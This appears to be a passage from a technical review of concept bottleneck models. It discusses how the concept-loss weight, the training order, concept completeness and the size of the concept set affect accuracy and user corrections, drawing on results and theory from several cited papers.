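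### What a low weight gives up

The drawback of a low λ is clearest when someone tries to correct the model. In their x-ray interventions, Koh and colleagues corrected the findings in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on validation data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for the prediction-only baseline.

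They then trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the value they had chosen. Replacing its predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased its error. Its units still had names such as "bone spur", but their values no longer matched the findings closely. The label predictor had been trained on those values, so the true ones were unfamiliar input.

The same weight of 0.01 per concept had worked on the birds, where it totaled 1.12, but on the x-rays it totaled only 0.1. Koh and colleagues also found little trade-off between task and concept error on the x-rays, so a low weight could gain little accuracy there. It gave up the possibility of improving predictions by correcting the model's findings. In the better-aligned models, correcting two findings reduced the error by about 0.1 grades.

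A second experiment, on CUB, kept λ fixed and changed the label predictor's input. The normal joint model passes on raw scores, called logits. Koh and colleagues trained another version that first converts each score to a probability. This raised the error rate from 19.9% to 22.4% and widened the gap to the baseline from 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the narrow range between 0 and 1 made training harder.

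Interventions worked better in the probability version. Correcting concepts had raised the accuracy of the independent and sequential bird models but not that of the normal joint model, which was the most accurate of the three before any correction. With probabilities, the researchers could insert the true value, 0 or 1, directly. The probability version's error was 2.5 points higher, or about 145 more test photographs, but a user could correct the model.

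Two models with the same task and concept accuracy can also differ in how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor on the x-rays with a single linear layer, both accuracies stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. A developer choosing λ should therefore measure accuracy after corrections on validation data.

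### A case where a lower weight helped corrections

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a seemingly opposite result. It varied λ from 0.1 to 3 in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives task accuracy averaged over the process of correcting concepts, from none to all.

| λ | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Average accuracy during correction (%) |
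|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.97 | 86.11 | 85.13 |
| 0.3 | 74.19 | 86.45 | 84.87 |
| 1 | 71.24 | 86.48 | 84.48 |
| 3 | 69.26 | 86.40 | 84.16 |

Raising the loss weight λ from 0.1 to 3 reduced task accuracy by 5.7 points and left concept accuracy almost unchanged. The lowest weight also worked best for interventions.

This is partly because the label predictor receives yes-or-no values, so a corrected concept looks like any other input, and because a separate loss term also trains the predictor on true concepts. Removing that term at λ = 1 lowered average accuracy during correction from 84.5% to 82.8%.

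The weights in this experiment were also higher than they appear. The concept loss covers 143 concepts together, and at λ = 0.1 its weighted value on test data was about 3.4, more than four times the task loss of 0.77. At λ = 3 it was over a hundred times the task loss. The experiment shows that a very high weight can needlessly reduce accuracy, but it didn't test a weight low enough for the task loss to dominate, as the x-ray experiment probably did.

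### How the order of training changes the balance

Sequential and independent training avoid gradient conflict in the concept layers because the task gradient never reaches those layers. But they also lose the accuracy that joint training gains by adjusting the concept values, and on CUB that gain was over four points.

Independent training has an advantage once a user corrects the predicted concepts, because its label predictor learned from true concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten x-ray findings with their true values, the independent model predicted the grade more accurately than the sequential and joint models, although it was less accurate than both without corrections. Independent training is therefore the better choice if a radiologist will check every finding, while joint or sequential training is better if the model will mostly run unattended.

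Developers can also combine sequential and joint training. Sinha and colleagues trained only the concept part for the first half of the training period, then trained the whole network jointly at a lower learning rate. The task loss could still change the learned concepts in the second half, but in smaller steps. Task and concept performance were both between those of sequential and joint training. The researchers did not show that this compromise beats joint training with a well-chosen λ.

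*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* first trains the concept part and the label predictor jointly, then freezes the concept part and refits the label predictor using the task loss alone. This second stage lets the label predictor adjust to the final concept values without changing them. Refitting can therefore recover some task accuracy, but it can't undo any drift in a concept's meaning from the joint stage.

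### Training text classifiers on human rationales

The same balancing problem arises with explanations that are not concepts. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) uses rationales, the words that people marked as the reason for a label. In a hateful post, for example, the rationale might be a single slur. The paper adds a loss that is lower when the classifier gives the correct label a higher score from the marked words than from random words in the same text.

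They gave the classification loss a weight w₁ and the rationale loss a weight 1 − w₁. A search algorithm chose the weights for 30 models spread along the Pareto front. They then measured how well explanations from LIME matched the human rationales, which they call *plausibility*. LIME estimates each word's influence by removing words and observing how the prediction changes.

The main test used DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech. Trained on labels alone, it reached 84.8% accuracy. The model with the most plausible explanations lost 0.8 points of accuracy and gained 1.1 points of plausibility. The average gain was small partly because about half of the explanations already matched the rationales perfectly. Among the rest, plausibility rose by 3.3 points.

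Plausibility rose in all nine combinations of three kinds of classifier and three data sets. Accuracy rose slightly in five combinations and fell by less than a point in three. In the ninth, a simple word-frequency model for hate speech, accuracy fell by 9.35 points and plausibility rose by 6.96 points. The rationale loss had 99.8% of the total weight in that case.

These small drops in accuracy are probably somewhat optimistic, because Resck and colleagues picked the nine models by hand using test results. Their search algorithm also requires convex losses, for which any local minimum is a global one. To meet this condition with language models, they trained only the final classification layer on the two losses and kept the earlier layers fixed. The experiment therefore shows how little accuracy a classifier loses by reweighting features it already has, whereas a concept bottleneck usually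 has to change the features themselves.

### Protecting the classification gradient

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested one-sided gradient correction in a small vision transformer for medical images. The network divides an image into 196 patches and computes the evidence each patch provides for a diagnosis. It averages this evidence to get the class score, so the map of evidence across patches is part of the prediction. An explanation loss penalizes disagreement between the maps from two depths of the network, and between the full-precision network and a simulated low-precision version of it.

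The training method first rescales the explanation gradient to the same length as the classification gradient. It then removes any part of the explanation gradient that conflicts with the classification gradient, as in the example above, and adds a tenth of the result to the classification gradient. Without rescaling, the direction of a PCGrad step would depend on the relative sizes of the gradients, as *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) shows for networks that solve physical equations.

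Angelakis trained the network in three ways on seven data sets, with 50 images per class and ten random seeds. The table gives the average improvement over an older network without patch evidence, on accuracy measures that run from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Average gain over the older network |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 0.0313 |
| Explanation loss added with weight 0.1 | 0.0309 |
| Explanation gradient rescaled and corrected | 0.0368 |

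In the control (middle row), simply adding the explanation loss reduced the gain by 0.0004, so the gradient method had almost no accuracy loss to remove. That method beat the plain sum by 0.0059 on average, but did better in only 42 of 70 paired runs. It also significantly improved three of ten explanation measures: two of stability under image noise, and one of how well the most important patches support the prediction on their own.

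The experiment doesn't show that removing conflict caused these improvements. The method also rescales the explanation gradient, which changes the effective λ. Angelakis did not test rescaling alone or compare the method with PCGrad or similar methods. The gradients conflicted in 45.9% of batches, close to the rate of about half expected for two unrelated gradients.

The weighting also limited the effect of any conflict. When the gradients have equal length and the explanation gradient has a weight of 0.1, even a directly opposed explanation gradient can cancel only 10% of the classification gradient. Training on radiologists' concept labels might need a much larger weight, and it requires more than agreement between two of the network's own maps, so the near-zero drop in accuracy here may not carry over to a concept bottleneck.

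## What does theory predict about the cost?

For linear models, theory predicts that concept supervision does not reduce accuracy and can even improve it, as long as the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the label. Koh and colleagues analyzed this case because their bottleneck models had graded knee x-rays slightly better than the prediction-only baseline. Later work covers multitask models and partial bottlenecks. None of these results predicts the size of the accuracy gap in a real network, but they help explain why the gap depends on the amount of training data and the quality of the concept labels.

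### The linear case

Suppose the input is d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance σ_X². Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σ_C². The label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². In the x-ray example, σ_C² would represent how inconsistently radiologists record the findings, and σ_Y² how inconsistently they turn findings into a grade.

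The baseline is a single linear regression from the inputs to the label. The bottleneck uses independent training, so it has one regression from the inputs to each concept and another from the true concepts to the label. No model can predict the noise, so Koh and colleagues compare *excess error*, which is a model's mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the baseline's approaches a limit of at most

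((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most about a tenth of the baseline's excess error.

The bottleneck has an advantage because label noise affects fewer of its weights. The baseline estimates d = 1,000 weights from labels that contain both label noise and concept noise, and for large n its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck, only concept noise affects the regressions with 1,000 weights, and it adds about dσ_C²/n. Label noise affects only the k = 10 weights between the concepts and the label, and it adds at most kσ_Y²/n.

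The next table keeps 1,000 inputs and σ_Y² = 1, and varies the number of concepts and the concept noise.

| Concepts (k) | Concept noise (σ_C²) | Upper limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 112 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

Increasing the number of concepts from 10 to 112 roughly doubles the ratio. Concept labels as noisy as the task label raise it fivefold, even with only 10 concepts. Under these assumptions, careless annotation is a bigger concern for data collection than a moderately long list of concepts.

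### Why the ratio never exceeds 1

If k is at most d, (k/d)σ_Y² is at most σ_Y², so the numerator cannot be larger than the denominator. This follows from the assumption that the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Under that assumption, both models can reach the best possible predictor with enough data, and they differ only in how quickly they do so.

The analysis therefore excludes the main reason a bottleneck might lose accuracy, which is information missing from the concepts. Missing information adds error that more training images do not remove.

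A small ratio also matters less as the data set grows, because both excess errors shrink toward zero. If σ_X² = 1, Koh and colleagues' formulas for finite n give the following total errors in the example with 10 concepts. The best possible error is 1.10.

| Training examples | Baseline error | Bottleneck error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 9% |
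| 100,000 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1% |

The bottleneck's excess error is about a tenth of the baseline's in every row, though a user would hardly notice the difference in the last row. This fits the x-ray experiment, where the sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the images to match the baseline. In the linear case, excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, so a bottleneck with a quarter of the baseline's excess error would likewise need a quarter of the data to match it.

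Some details of the analysis favor the bottleneck. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues fit its two stages on separate data sets of n examples each, but fit the baseline on only one. If the bottleneck had to divide n examples between the stages, the ratio would double, to 0.20 in the main example and 1.82 in the example with the noisiest concepts. A hospital whose x-rays all have both findings and grades would not need to divide them. They also assume that the concepts are uncorrelated and equally noisy, whereas bone spurs and joint narrowing often appear in the same knee.

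The theory also matches the experiments only loosely. The proof covers independent training, which showed no clear advantage over the baseline on x-rays and did worse on birds. The linear case shows that concept labels can reduce the amount of data needed, but it doesn't show whether a particular network will benefit.

### The learning coefficient

Another line of theory describes how quickly a Bayesian learner improves with more data. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, giving more influence to those that fit the training data well. Its error can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For large n, the expected error is about Λ/n, where n is the number of training examples and Λ is the *learning coefficient*. A model with Λ = 50 therefore needs about half as much data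 as a model with Λ = 100 to reach the same error.

If every set of weights gives different predictions, Λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a smaller Λ, because many sets of weights give identical predictions. For example, a linear network computes ABx, where B turns the inputs x into hidden units and A turns the hidden units into outputs. Doubling all the weights into one hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Λ describes how quickly the region of nearly correct weights shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Redundancy slows this shrinking, which makes good weights easier to find.

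Concept labels take the freedom away, as Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, proved. If a hidden unit has to match the recorded severity of a bone spur, nobody can double its weights without making it wrong. For a linear bottleneck with N inputs, H concepts and M outputs, the learning coefficient is

Λ = H(M + N)/2

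Λ is half the number of weights, so a bottleneck network with 20 inputs, 10 concepts and 5 outputs has 250 weights and Λ = 125. An ordinary linear network of the same shape has a Λ of at most 50, because its map from 20 inputs to 5 outputs contains 100 independent numbers. With 1,000 training examples, the expected errors would be about 0.125 for the bottleneck network and at most 0.05 for the ordinary one.

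The figures 125 and 50 measure different errors, so the difference between them is not an accuracy gap. The ordinary network's error includes only its mistakes about the five outputs. The bottleneck's error also includes its mistakes about the ten concepts, and 200 of its 250 weights connect the inputs to those concepts.

The formula changes little for classification. With M possible classes, M − 1 replaces M, because the class probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. Yes-or-no concepts count the same as numerical ones.

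### Comparison with a multitask model

A multitask model, like a bottleneck model, predicts both the concepts and the outputs, so comparing their learning coefficients is fairer. Hayashi and Sawada treat the multitask model as an ordinary network with extra outputs for the concepts. Its hidden units have no assigned meaning, so it keeps the redundancy that the bottleneck loses. Which model has the lower Λ depends on the number of hidden units and on how many the true relationship requires.

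In the running example, suppose that the true relationship is itself a bottleneck with ten concepts, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The formulas then give these values:

| Model | Hidden units | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 10 | 125 |
| Multitask | 10 | 125 |
| Multitask | 15 | 137.5 |
| Multitask | 25 or more | 150 |

With ten hidden units, requiring the label to pass through the concepts has no effect on Λ. With more, the multitask model has spare capacity and learns more slowly, although the redundancy limits the slowdown. At 25 hidden units, its Λ is 150, well below 437.5, which is half its 875 weights.

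The multitask model has the advantage when the concepts overlap. If six underlying features determined all ten concepts and all five outputs, a multitask model with six hidden units would have Λ = 87. A bottleneck could not be that compact because it needs a unit for each concept. Its Λ would fall slightly below 125, because overlapping concepts give the label predictor some redundancy, but it would stay well above 87. Many bird attributes overlap this way. For example, a bird with a black back often has black wings.

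In the bird experiment, the multitask model made fewer mistakes than the joint bottleneck, as the theory predicts. Overlap between attributes may be the reason, but the multitask model could also use details that no attribute covers, which the linear analysis excludes by assumption.

### A bound for partial bottlenecks

In their 2024 paper, Hayashi and Sawada could not find the exact learning coefficient, Λ, of a partial bottleneck, but they proved an upper bound. Λ is at most the sum of the learning coefficients of two separate networks: an ordinary linear network with only the free units and a full bottleneck with only the supervised units.

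Take the same 20 inputs, 5 outputs and 10 hidden units, but supervise only four of the units. The supervised part contributes 4 × (5 + 20)/2 = 50. The contribution of the six free units depends on the true rank of their part, meaning the smallest number of hidden units that could do the same job. If that rank is 2, a theorem by Aoyagi and Watanabe for ordinary linear networks gives

(6 × 5 + 2 × (20 − 6))/2 = 29

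The partial bottleneck therefore has a Λ of at most 50 + 29 = 79, compared with 125 for the full bottleneck. With 1,000 examples, its expected error would be at least 0.046 lower. Even at the highest possible rank, 5, the free units contribute 50 and the bound is 100, which is still below 125.

The reduction comes entirely from the free units. Six supervised units would contribute 75 instead of 29. If the true rank of the free part stays at 2, the bound rises by 11 with each supervised unit, from 35 with none to 123 with eight.

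Hayashi and Sawada conclude that partial bottlenecks should outperform full ones, but they also note that the two models predict different numbers of concepts. The full bottleneck's error covers ten concepts, while the partial one's covers four. If a hospital needed all ten findings and predicted the other six with a separate linear regression, that regression's 120 weights would add 60 to Λ and bring the bound to 139. The partial bottleneck would then have no guaranteed advantage over the full bottleneck, whose bound is 125, so much of the apparent gain comes from predicting fewer concepts.

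They also suggest that the bound favors training the whole network at once over independent or sequential training. The proof gives little support for this, because its two hypothetical networks divide the hidden units into supervised and free ones, whereas independent and sequential training divide the network into a concept part and a label predictor.

### How far the linear results apply

All these learning coefficients are for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Hayashi and Sawada point out that such a network could take its inputs from the features of a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, which makes the theory relevant to some practical models. The theory does not cover networks like those in the bird experiment, where training changed every layer.

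Developers also usually train one set of weights by gradient steps on small random batches of data, rather than averaging over all possible weights. Some theoretical work connects the weights this method finds to those a Bayesian learner would favor, but Hayashi and Sawada list the difference in error between the two methods as an open problem. Their 2024 paper contains no experiments that could show how large the difference is.

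The theory also assumes that the truth is *realizable*, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the real relationship exactly. Without this assumption, Λ/n describes only how quickly the model approaches the best performance that any setting of its weights can achieve. Two models with the same Λ can still differ in accuracy because one has a better achievable best. For a bottleneck with a poor list of concepts, that difference could be larger than any difference Λ describes.

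### When a constraint improves accuracy

A more general argument includes the loss of accuracy that the linear results leave out. A constraint on a network can add fitting error, because the network can no longer match the data as closely. It can also remove estimation error, because the network has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns in the training set. The constraint improves accuracy when it removes more estimation error than the fitting error it adds.

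*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* states this condition for an extra loss term on an ordinary bottleneck. The term encourages the network's filters, which detect small visual patterns, to form groups that respond to similar images. The argument starts from a standard type of bound, in which the error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the number of examples. Suppose the extra term raises the training error from 10% to 11% but lowers the penalty from 8 points to 5. The bound then falls from 18% to 16%.

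A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error, since the actual error could be well below both bounds. The paper also doesn't calculate either side of the condition for its own models, so its results are consistent with the condition but don't test it. In its experiments, the loss term raised task accuracy from 65.3% to 68.7% on CUB, from 75.4% to 75.9% on AwA2, and from 51.2% to 53.2% on CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the models with and without the term used separately chosen settings.

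By the same reasoning, the advantage of supervising concepts through a bottleneck should shrink as data accumulates, because more examples reduce estimation error but not a fixed fitting error. This matches the bird experiment, where the baseline became more accurate than the joint bottleneck as the number of training images grew.

The linear case gives a rough idea of where the two models cross. For large n, the bottleneck's saving in estimation error is about (d − k)σ_Y²/n. If the restriction to concepts adds a fixed error Δ, the models are equally accurate when

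n = (d − k)σ_Y²/Δ

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the bottleneck and the baseline would be equally accurate at about 19,800 examples. The bottleneck would be more accurate than the baseline with 10,000 examples, but less accurate with 100,000. Halving Δ would double the crossing point, so a bottleneck with a better list of concepts would stay more accurate up to a larger number of examples.

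### A bound for concepts that carry less information

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* offers a more specific version of the argument for its penalty on the information that concepts carry about the image. The penalty has weight β, and the proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Such a bound considers a whole distribution of trained networks, Q, and compares it with a distribution P chosen before training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

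error on new data ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution. A network that memorizes many details of its training data has moved it far and gets a large penalty. The paper argues that limiting the information in the concepts also limits this movement. If β is small enough, the information penalty then raises the training error slightly but lowers the second term by more.

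The proof requires β to be very small, less than 1/(2√(2nA)), where A is KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) for the ordinary bottleneck. With δ = 0.05 and 6,000 training images, about as many as CUB has, this limit is about 0.0016 if training leaves the distribution unchanged (Q = P), and smaller otherwise. The main experiments used β = 0.5, roughly 300 times this limit, and the smallest value tested was 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the accuracy gains in the paper.

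The proof also has a weak step, because it treats a penalty on the information in the concepts as if it were a penalty on KL(Q‖P). The earlier result it relies on shows only that this information cannot exceed the average of KL(Q‖P), so reducing the information does not have to reduce KL(Q‖P). The standard PAC-Bayes theorem also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, but the paper's cross-entropy loss can grow without limit.

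Measurements of the trained networks also don't fully support the proposed mechanism. In IntCEM, one of the newer designs, the penalty reduced the information that the concepts carried about the images, as intended. But ordinary bottlenecks compressed the images more without the penalty than with it. The researchers suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful information along with the noise. If so, the penalty helps those models by preserving information the task needs, not by reducing complexity as the proof describes.

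The accuracy results are mixed, which is consistent with a theory whose predictions hold only under certain conditions. The penalty improved every concept model on CUB, but on AwA2 its effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. Even if the theorem were flawless, it would not bound the accuracy gap, because it compares one bottleneck with another and counts concept errors together with task errors.

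## How much accuracy does a missing concept cost?

The linear theory assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. If they don't, the loss of accuracy depends on how well the remaining concepts can substitute for the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an independent bottleneck on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes, and it identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that could also use other image features identified 73.3%.

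### Completeness as a difference in log loss

Let X be the input, C the concepts and Y the label. The entropy H(Y | C) measures how uncertain the label remains once the concepts are known, in bits. The conditional mutual information

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

measures how much the input still reveals about the label when the concepts are already known. A concept set is complete if this quantity is zero.

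It also equals an increase in prediction error, measured by log loss. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a model that receives some information Z, the average log loss is H(Y | Z) plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so the lowest achievable average loss is H(Y | Z). This minimum is H(Y | X) for a model that receives the image and H(Y | C) for one that receives only the concepts.

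If the concepts are a function of the input, anyone who knows X also knows C, so H(Y | X, C) = H(Y | X). Therefore

H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | C)

The left side is the rise in the best achievable log loss when a model has to work from the concepts alone.

Human concept labels don't always meet the condition. A radiologist might record a finding using an earlier x-ray, so those labels could predict the grade better than the image does. But a network's concept predictions are always a function of its input, so the equation holds for them.

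### An example with four species

Suppose four bird species are equally common, and each has a different combination of two yes-or-no concepts, black wings and a white belly. A model given both concepts can identify every bird with a log loss of 0. Without the belly concept, two equally likely species remain for each wing color, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and the lowest possible log loss rises from 0 to 1 bit.

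The same missing concept would matter less if one species in each pair were much more common than the other. If the common species made up 90% of each pair, a model that always gave it a probability of 90% would have 90% accuracy and a log loss of 0.47 bits. Dropping the belly concept would not affect accuracy or log loss at all if the list also contained "white throat" and birds had white throats exactly when they had white bellies.

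Log loss can also rise when accuracy stays the same. Suppose half of all patients have a bone spur. Of those with a spur, 90% need treatment, compared with 60% of the others. With or without the spur as an input, the most accurate model predicts treatment for everyone and is right 75% of the time. Without it, the best possible log loss is 0.09 bits higher, because the model has to give every patient the same 75% risk. A doctor who uses the predicted risk loses information that the accuracy gap doesn't measure.

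### When complete concepts are not enough

A label predictor can be too simple to use complete concepts. Suppose a patient's label is "asymmetric" if exactly one knee has a bone spur. The concepts "spur in the left knee" (c₁) and "spur in the right knee" (c₂) completely determine this label, which is their exclusive or (XOR).

A linear layer computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts "asymmetric" if the result is positive. It is right about patients with no spurs only if b < 0, and about patients with a spur in one knee only if w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0. The layer therefore wrongly predicts "asymmetric" for patients with spurs in both knees.

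If the four cases are equally common, a linear rule can get at most three of them right. Minimizing log loss does worse, because the best linear solution gives every patient a probability of 50%. Its loss is one bit, the same as with no concepts.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested this task and two other artificial ones, using joint training and a linear label predictor throughout. In the second task, the label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the concepts give only the sign of each number. In the third, the label is whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction, and the concepts record whether each arrow agrees with a fixed reference direction. The first column below shows the highest accuracy any predictor could reach from the true concepts, calculated from how the researchers generated the data.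 The other columns show the accuracies they measured.

| Task | Limit from true concepts (%) | Yes-or-no bottleneck (%) | Probability bottleneck (%) | No concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.3 |
| Sum of two numbers | 75 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Two arrows | 75 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 97.6 |

On XOR, the linear layer causes the whole 48-point gap. On the arrows, the incomplete concepts account for only the drop from about 98% to 75%. The linear layer causes the rest, because the label depends on whether the two concepts match.

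On the sum task, the yes-or-no bottleneck performs about as well as the concepts allow, given that there were only 600 test examples. The version that passes on probabilities scores 23 points above that limit, so its probabilities must contain more information than the signs of the numbers. For instance, the network could output 0.99 for a number far above zero and 0.6 for one just above it. This extra information is leakage, and it hides that the concepts are incomplete.

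XOR is difficult for a linear layer because one label covers two separate combinations of concepts. If each species has a single combination of its own, as in CUB's class-level labels, a linear layer can identify any number of species by counting how many attributes match each one's profile. For labels like "asymmetric", a developer can add a hidden layer to the label predictor, but this makes its weights harder to interpret. Alternatively, the developer can add a third concept, "spurs in both knees", so that a linear layer is enough.

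### Removing concepts from real data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the 112 bird attributes. Ordinary bottlenecks became less accurate with fewer attributes, but models that gave the label predictor additional numbers were barely affected. Their own design, which represents each concept by a vector, reached 77.1% accuracy with all 112 attributes and 76.8% with 28.

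In Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments, removing attributes lowered the accuracy of independently trained bottlenecks more than that of other ordinary bottlenecks. An independent model's label predictor sees only true yes-or-no labels in training, so it can't learn to use any other information in the concept values. A joint model can learn to encode extra information in those values. For example, if the attribute that separates crows from ravens is missing, it can learn to output 0.7 for "black wings" on crows and 0.9 on ravens. Both values count as a correct "yes", so concept accuracy doesn't change.

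Accuracy recovered this way can disappear when someone corrects the concepts. On a version of the animal data set AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 attributes, joint bottlenecks with an extra loss term were at first more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy dropped as Espinosa Zarlenga replaced predicted concepts with true values. If a model distinguishes a crow from a raven by predicting 0.7 for one and 0.9 for the other on the same concept, correcting both values to 1 erases the difference.

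A missing concept also lowers accuracy only slightly if the network couldn't have used it anyway. In the 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a task from eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs. Each of the 256 possible combinations was a class, and the models received labels for only six of the attributes. If the two missing attributes were balanced and unrelated to the rest, a model that knew the six perfectly could reach only 25% accuracy. But the network without concepts reached only 26.8%, probably because the images were small and fewer than 12,000 were used for training. The bottleneck that passed on probabilities reached 25.1% and the yes-or-no version 24.2%, so missing a quarter of the attributes left them only about 2 points behind.

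### How many concepts to include

Adding concepts reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it also gives the label predictor more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), analyzed this balance for linear models. The input is a vector of d numbers from a pretrained network, spread equally in all directions, and the label is an exact weighted sum of them. Each concept is a direction in this space. The quantity ε measures how much of the true weight vector lies outside the directions that the concepts cover. With n training examples and k concepts, the expected squared error of the concept model is

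R_C = (1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1))) · R_B + n(1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))) · ε

where R_B is the error of a regression on the full input. The first term favors small concept sets. The second is the error from missing concepts, and it grows with the number of examples.

The table applies the formula to d = 512 and a true weight vector of length 1. The short list has 50 concepts and misses 5% of the squared length (ε = 0.05), while the long list has 200 and misses 1%.

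| Training examples | No concepts | 50 concepts, ε = 0.05 | 200 concepts, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.832 | 0.851 |
| 300 | 0.414 | 0.237 | 0.275 |
| 450 | 0.121 | 0.075 | 0.066 |
| 500 | 0.023 | 0.053 | 0.020 |

The short list is better with 50 or 300 examples, and the long list is better with 450 or more. With 500 examples, the model using the short list has more than twice the error of the model without concepts. By the same formula, a concept that repeats others or is unrelated to the label increases the error, because it raises k without reducing ε.

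The formula probably understates the benefit of a good concept set. It describes fitting the weights on the full input and then removing the part of them outside the concept directions. A regression trained directly on 50 complete concepts would find the exact answer from 50 examples, because the labels contain no noise. With the same 50 examples, the formula puts the error at 91% of the baseline's.

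The researchers tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. GPT-4 proposed the concepts, and the vision-language model CLIP scored each image on them. Sets of fewer than 100 concepts worked better when training images were scarce, and sets of more than 200 worked better when there were plenty of images. The smaller sets were subsets of the larger ones, so the extra concepts caused the difference.

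A concept on the list can still be partly missing if the network detects it poorly. In a linear regression, random error in one concept shrinks its estimated weight toward zero. If the error varies as much as the concept, the weight falls by half. The weights of the other concepts also shift, so one unreliable concept can distort the whole label predictor.

### Adding concepts where a teacher disagrees

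A developer who doesn't know which concepts are missing can compare the bottleneck with a more accurate model. *AnyBottle* does this with a *teacher*, a small two-layer network that predicts the label from the features of a frozen pretrained network. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent those features as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The dictionary for images has 8,192 patterns, all initially unnamed.

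In each round, the method:

1. fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the concepts chosen so far;
2. picks the images with the largest remaining errors;
3. finds the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck;
4. lists the patterns that are active there and adds the one that best explains the remaining error.

The process stops when the bottleneck is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class data set, round 11 added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped the model recognize chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls.

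The table compares this method with a version that picks patterns at random. The gap is the teacher's accuracy minus the bottleneck's, averaged over classes, so a negative gap means the bottleneck was more accurate.

| Data set | Concepts chosen | Gap (points) | Concepts, random choice | Gap, random choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 classes) | 34 | −0.3 | 185 | −0.2 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | 1.8 | 129 | 1.4 |
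| Machines-15 | 110 | −0.3 | 265 | −0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | −1.1 | 231 | −1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | 2.2 | 428 | 11.7 |

On the first five data sets, random patterns work about as well as carefully selected ones if there are enough of them, so selection mostly makes the list shorter. On skin lesions, which patterns are chosen matters much more than how many. The selected and random lists are almost the same length, but the random one loses 9.5 points more.

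The last concepts added to the list usually improve accuracy only a little. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, the bottleneck reaches 90% of its final accuracy with the first 27 concepts or fewer, but on skin lesions this takes 135.

The method can't add a concept that the dictionary lacks. With a dictionary trained only on general web images, the gap on skin lesions was 12.4 points. It fell to 2.2 after the researchers adjusted the dictionary so that the teacher made nearly the same predictions from the reconstructed features as from the originals. That adjustment makes the patterns more useful for the task, but not necessarily easier to name. An automated agent names the patterns only after they are selected, and the researchers recommend that people check the names.

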